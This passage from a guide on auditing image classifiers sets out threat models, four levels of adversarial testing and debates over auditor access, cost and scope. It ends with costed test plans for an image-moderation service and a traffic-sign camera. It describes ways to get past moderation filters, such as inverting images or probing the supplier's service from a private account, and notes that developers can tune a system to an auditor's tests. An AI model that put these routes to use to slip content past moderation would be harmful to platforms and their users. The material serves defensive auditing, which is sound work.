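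The number of tries an attacker can make determines how often the tester should repeat each attack. Attackers can sometimes make those tries outside the product. Suppose a platform buys its moderation from a cloud company and suspends users after five rejected uploads. An attacker could open an account with the same cloud company and test images there without the platform seeing them. Amazon charges a tenth of a cent per image, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, so 1,000 tries would cost $1. The tester should therefore give the five-upload limit little weight unless the platform adds its own checks that outsiders can't try elsewhere.

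Finally, the choice of test pictures depends on which error does harm. Tests on unsafe pictures measure how often the system misses them, and tests on harmless pictures measure false alarms. A product usually needs both, because a service that rejected every picture would get a perfect score on the unsafe ones.

The answers for three products might look like this.

| Question | Face unlock on a phone | Assistant that answers questions about photographs | Sorter for holiday photographs |
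|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | A thief | Someone spreading a false claim | Nobody |
| What can they change? | Anything they hold up to the camera | Every pixel of a photograph they publish | – |
| Does a person look? | No | Yes, the readers | Yes, the owner |
| How many tries? | A few before the phone asks for a code | Unlimited, on a private account | – |
| Which error does harm? | Accepting the wrong face | A believable false answer | Neither does much |
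| What to test first | Printed photographs and masks | Transfer attacks at small budgets, misleading words | Noise, blur, unfamiliar places |

### Four levels of test

Tests fall into four levels, from least to most demanding. The ranking is based on staff time and the difficulty of getting access, because no level needs much computing.

| Level | Access the tester needs | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Who would require it |
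|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | Permission to submit pictures | These edits rarely work at these strengths | Anyone can cause the error, perhaps by accident | Testers who copy real attackers or check what the model has learned |
| Transfer attacks | The same, plus public models | These surrogates did not work, though others might | An outsider can prepare a working picture without contacting the product | Testers who copy real attackers, if altered pictures can circulate |
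| Query attacks | The product with its real limits switched on | The limits stop this attack as long as they stay in place | The limits do not protect the product | Testers who copy real attackers, if outsiders can see the answers |
| White-box attacks | The weights, or gradients computed from them | Errors within this budget are hard to find, if the attack was adaptive | Errors exist close to ordinary pictures, though outsiders may not find them | Testers who want to withstand the strongest attack |

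Tests at the first level should cover weak edits as thoroughly as strong ones. Alecci and colleagues found that many moderation decisions changed at low or moderate strength, when the picture was still clearly recognisable. Testers should add controls, such as a blank mask in place of a logo, if they want to know what the model has learned, but they can leave them out if they only want to know whether an attacker would succeed.

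Failing a transfer attack test proves that the attack is possible, but passing may only mean that the testers chose poor surrogate models. Results also go out of date quickly, as the stronger attacks of 2026 showed. *Auto-ART* lists eight unchecked assumptions in robustness research and ranks the assumption that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as the most consequential. A company should therefore look for newer attacks before each major release.

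The results of a query-attack test depend on the product's limits. Furon's lecture slides *Security of AI/ML* (2024) report results for SurFree, a label-only attack that searches in random directions. Under a strict limit on distortion, it succeeded on 23% of ImageNet pictures with 500 queries, 31% with 1,000 and 50% with 2,000. With a distortion limit six times looser, it succeeded on 90% with 500 queries. A company that raised its query limit from 500 to 2,000 after the test could therefore double the attack's success rate without changing the model.

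White-box attacks need far smaller changes than black-box attacks. Furon shows one photograph of a nail being mislabeled at a distortion of 84.9 for random noise, 28.8 for JPEG compression, 6.6 for a black-box attack and 0.2 for a white-box attack. An undefended model will almost certainly fail a white-box test, so the tester learns more by recording the smallest distortion at which the attack works than by recording only the failure. The test matters most if the developer claims that the model is robust or if outsiders can get the weights.

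At every level that uses computed perturbations, the tester should save each altered picture as an ordinary image file and reload it before counting a success. Attack software works with decimals, but image files store whole numbers, so rounding can erase very small changes. Furon extracted the panda pictures from the 2014 paper's file and ran them through a current copy of the network. The copy labelled the altered panda "giant panda" with 69% confidence, compared with 60% for the original. The copy may have differed from the 2014 network, which could explain part of the result. Attacks that account for rounding remain about as effective.

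A company does not have to run the tests at all four levels. If a simple edit causes too many errors, the company should fix that before paying for harder tests. If the product passes, the tester should continue up to the highest level that an attacker in the threat model could reach.

### Whether auditors need to see inside the model

A company's engineers can test a model they built at all four levels, but an outside auditor often gets only black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. At the time, all publicly known outside audits of the leading AI systems had relied on black-box access alone.

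They argue that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so unusual failures, including adversarial examples, are easy to miss. The choice of inputs also affects the result, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers on those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor cannot test parts of the system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it, and can learn little from the outputs about the cause of any failure.

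White-box access lets the auditor use gradients. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, as Casper and colleagues point out. Some, for example, use many queries to estimate a gradient that could be computed exactly from the weights. Casper and colleagues consider a white-box audit better at finding problems, even if customers will only ever have black-box access. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results, so that auditors can concentrate on what the developer has not tried. They think a weak audit can do harm because it may give the public unjustified confidence in the system.

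A practising auditor objected the following month in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that good black-box auditors use all the historical data they can get to examine how the system treated real people, so they don't have to guess which inputs matter. According to the post, auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and engineers should find the cause, because an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. The post also argues that a system's internal reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good range of tests.

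This reply is convincing for audits of discrimination, where the company's records show the harm. A new vision system has no such records, and even later records would contain few of the inputs an attacker will choose. mathbabe is right that an auditor can fail a system without explaining the failure, but the auditor still has to find it. Using gradients to find adversarial examples is far more efficient than searching through old pictures.

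Other researchers take positions in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes disputes over audit methods largely to low access, and expects better access to prevent them. For image classifiers, black-box access is enough for the first three levels of test, which cover most of what an outsider could do to a closed service. An auditor needs white-box access to check a robustness claim or judge the risk if the weights leak.

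### Secrecy and cost

Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their models, since even limited access can reveal a good deal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone can use the probabilities a model returns to work out its size and parts of its design.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can run white-box methods through a server without receiving the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving each auditor only the access their job requires. Technical evaluators would see the weights in a room with no outside network connection and no way to export data, while general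 auditors would see only policies and records.

Image attacks suit this arrangement well, because projected gradient descent needs gradients for particular pictures, not the weights. But a server that returned gradients would still leak information about the weights. For a linear classifier, a single gradient of the score is the complete list of weights. Each gradient from a deep network reveals much less, but an auditor could collect many. The company can reduce this risk by running the auditor's attack on its own server and returning only the altered pictures and the model's answers. But it should not watch the test while it runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for test environments that prevent such monitoring, so that developers can't tune a system to the auditor's questions.

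Cost is a stronger objection. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and give very uncertain cost estimates. A black-box audit of one system would take from a few weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. A broader audit with partial access to the models' internals would take months and cost $1 million or more. Continuous audits with full access could cost several million dollars a year, and they think the most demanding kind is not yet feasible. These audits also cover cyberattacks, stolen models and how a company makes safety decisions. A white-box test of one image classifier is a far smaller job, so these estimates are a poor guide to its cost.

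Audits take up the developer's staff time, and a long one can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies follow standard procedures and appoint one person to deal with the auditor. They also propose matching the auditor's access to the risk. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, partial access for a much more capable model, and full access when the release decision depends on the result. Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

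Many companies don't have the weights to give an auditor. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that a business deploying another company's model usually has the logs and settings but not the weights or training data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that AI companies are becoming more secretive as they compete, although some publish their models. A buyer can ask for white-box results in the contract. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can still run the first three levels of test, but should treat the supplier's robustness claims as unproven. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

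### What the scope statement should fix

Before the tests begin, the auditor and the company should write down what the result will apply to, including whether the auditor will attack the model alone or the whole product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The sticker tests on production cars showed how much results for the model alone can differ from results for the whole car. Testing both is better if the company can afford it, because the comparison shows how much the rest of the product helps.

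Companies often run several versions of a model, such as a cheaper one or one with looser filters for a particular customer, and a good result for the main version does not cover the others. Results depend on settings as well as weights. If an edit lowers an unsafe picture's score from 0.90 to 0.55, a service with a threshold of 0.5 still blocks it, but one with a threshold of 0.6 lets it through. The auditor should record the threshold, the filters and the rules that decide which model handles which picture, and should check that customers get the configuration that was tested.

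**Preprocessing.** Resizing, cropping and compression can all change the result, so the auditor should submit pictures in the formats and sizes that users upload.

**Shared encoders.** If the product uses a public image encoder, an attacker can compute the encoder's gradients on their own hardware, so a transfer attack comes close to a white-box one. The scope statement should name the encoder, and the auditor should include it among the surrogate models. A more robust encoder may help every product that uses it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes Robust CLIP, a method with this aim. But the auditor must still test the finished product, because a better encoder did not clearly make LLaVA more robust to written words.

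An audit result should come with conditions and lapse when they no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. New weights, a new threshold or a new filter should each trigger a retest. Suppliers may not tell customers about such changes, but a customer can check for them by sending the same 200 pictures every day and comparing the scores, which costs about $73 a year at Amazon's price. If the scores shift, the customer repeats the full test. Suppliers also withdraw features. AWS closed batch moderation of images to new customers from 30 April 2026, according to a notice on its *Amazon Rekognition Image* page, so a company that had planned its tests around that feature might have had to start again.

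The auditor should also test what happens after the model makes a mistake. If an edit gets 6% of unsafe pictures past the model and human reviewers catch two thirds of those, the product misses 2%. The auditor has to measure the share that reviewers catch using attacked pictures, because reviewers may never see mistakes the model makes with high confidence, as with the phishing detector.

The full audit report should go to the people who decide whether to release the product, and to regulators where the law requires it. A public summary can leave out the exact attack settings that worked until the company has fixed the problem, but it should still give the failure rates, the version, the date and the auditor's level of access. Casper and colleagues consider the level of access essential, since readers can't interpret a clean result without it.

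### An illustrative plan for an image-moderation service

The plan below is an illustration. Its numbers show how the choices fit together and are not a recommended standard.

A platform lets people upload pictures and buys its moderation from a cloud company, without access to the model's weights. Spammers and people who share banned pictures gain from errors. They can change every pixel, their audience doesn't mind visible edits, and they can make thousands of tries through their own accounts with the cloud company. Misses do the most harm, but false alarms annoy ordinary users.

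The tester takes 400 pictures from existing research datasets. Three hundred are unsafe pictures that the service flags, with 100 each of sexual, violent and self-harm content. The other 100 are harmless pictures that the service accepts, including some that come close to breaking the rules, such as medical photographs and paintings of nudes.

The tester then applies 12 edits: inversion, greyscale, swapped colour values, blur, random noise, scattered black and white pixels, compression, cropping, rotation, an emoji, a logo and an unrelated word. Each edit has three strengths. Some edits have no natural scale, and the tester can vary how much of the picture they cover instead. Blending an inverted picture with the original would not work, because an equal mixture turns every pixel the same grey. The total is

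400 pictures × 12 edits × 3 strengths = 14,400 queries.

At AWS's price of $0.001 per picture, these queries cost $14.40. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* gives the first 1,000 queries each month free and charges $1.50 per 1,000 after that, so the same test costs $20.10. Sending the 400 unedited pictures first, to confirm the service's decisions, adds 40 cents on AWS or 60 cents on Google Cloud.

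Labour costs much more than the queries. Suppose an engineer spends five days on the test at $600 a day, and raters spend five hours at $30 an hour checking a sample of the edited pictures that got through. The total with Amazon's service is about $3,164. Queries make up less than 0.5% of that, so testing fewer edits to save on them would make little sense.

The platform should set its acceptance limits before it sees any results. In this example, for each edit at each strength, it requires 95% confidence that no more than 5% of unsafe pictures get through, and 95% confidence that no more than 10% of harmless ones cause false alarms. With 300 unsafe and 100 harmless pictures, that allows at most eight misses and four false alarms for each edit and strength.

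The limits apply to each edit separately because an attacker will choose the one that works best. If 11 edits never worked and the twelfth always did, the average miss rate would be only 8%. But even a service whose true miss rate was 2% for every edit would probably fail at least one of the 36 combinations, because it would have a 15% chance of exceeding eight misses on each. If a service fails narrowly, the tester can repeat that test on a larger set of new pictures and judge all the results together.

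None of the three commercial services that Alecci and colleagues tested would be likely to meet the 5% limit. They would miss between 19 and 132 of 300 inverted pornographic pictures at their measured rates.

The platform cannot retrain a supplier's model, but it can change what it sends. For example, it could submit an inverted copy of every upload with the original and block the picture if the service flags either. This would undo a full inversion, but double the number of queries and give the service two chances to raise a false alarm. The tester would have to repeat both halves of the test to find out whether the change was worthwhile. The platform could instead send more pictures to human reviewers, or choose another supplier.

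If the service passes, the tester moves on to transfer attacks. Computing perturbations for 100 of the unsafe pictures at two budgets costs about $6.80, using the earlier method and prices for commercial models. Submitting each result five times costs another $1 at Amazon's rate. A query attack on 20 pictures with 1,000 queries each adds $20. The tester should run the query attack twice, once against the cloud service alone and once through the platform with all its limits switched on. White-box testing would need the supplier's help, so the platform can only ask the supplier for its own results and which attack produced them.

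### How the plan changes for a sign-reading camera

A camera that reads traffic signs needs different tests, mainly because the attacker cannot edit the picture.

| Choice | Moderation service | Sign-reading camera |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The uploaded file | The sign, or something near it |
| Who else sees it | Users who want the picture | Drivers and road workers |
| What counts as one trial | One picture | One whole approach to a sign |
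| Harmful error | Mainly a miss | A missed sign or a false one |
| Changes to test | Colours, noise, logos, words | Dirt, fading, stickers, glare, false signs |
| Strengths | Three settings | Distance, angle, speed and light |
| White-box tests | Only with the supplier's help | Possible if the car maker has the weights |

A trial has to cover the car's whole approach to a sign because some cars store a sign after detecting it once. The tester records whether the car showed the right sign in time, not the share of video frames the model classified correctly. Showing a false sign even once counts as a failure.

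Real trials also take far longer. At ten minutes each, 14,400 approaches would take 2,400 hours, or 300 eight-hour working days. The manufacturer would therefore run most of the tests in a simulator and use the results to choose a few changes to test on the road. Testing five changes with 60 varied approaches each would take drivers 50 hours. If a change caused no errors in 60 approaches, its failure rate would be below about 5%, at 95% confidence. The drivers should include long distances, where AdvScene's simulations were less accurate.

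White-box attacks are a higher priority if the manufacturer has the weights, because its engineers can then design stickers against the actual detector instead of a surrogate. Query attacks matter less because a stranger cannot see the detector's outputs in a car on the road, but they are still a risk because someone who owns the same model of car can test printed signs in private.

The fallback also needs its own test. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists combining a camera with a laser scanner as one defence for vision systems. A laser scanner can help the car notice an obstacle the camera missed, but it does not normally read the number on a speed limit sign. A map can supply the usual limit, but not a temporary one at roadworks. For each type of sign, the manufacturer should find out which other source of information could correct the camera, and test the car with that source missing or out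 of date.
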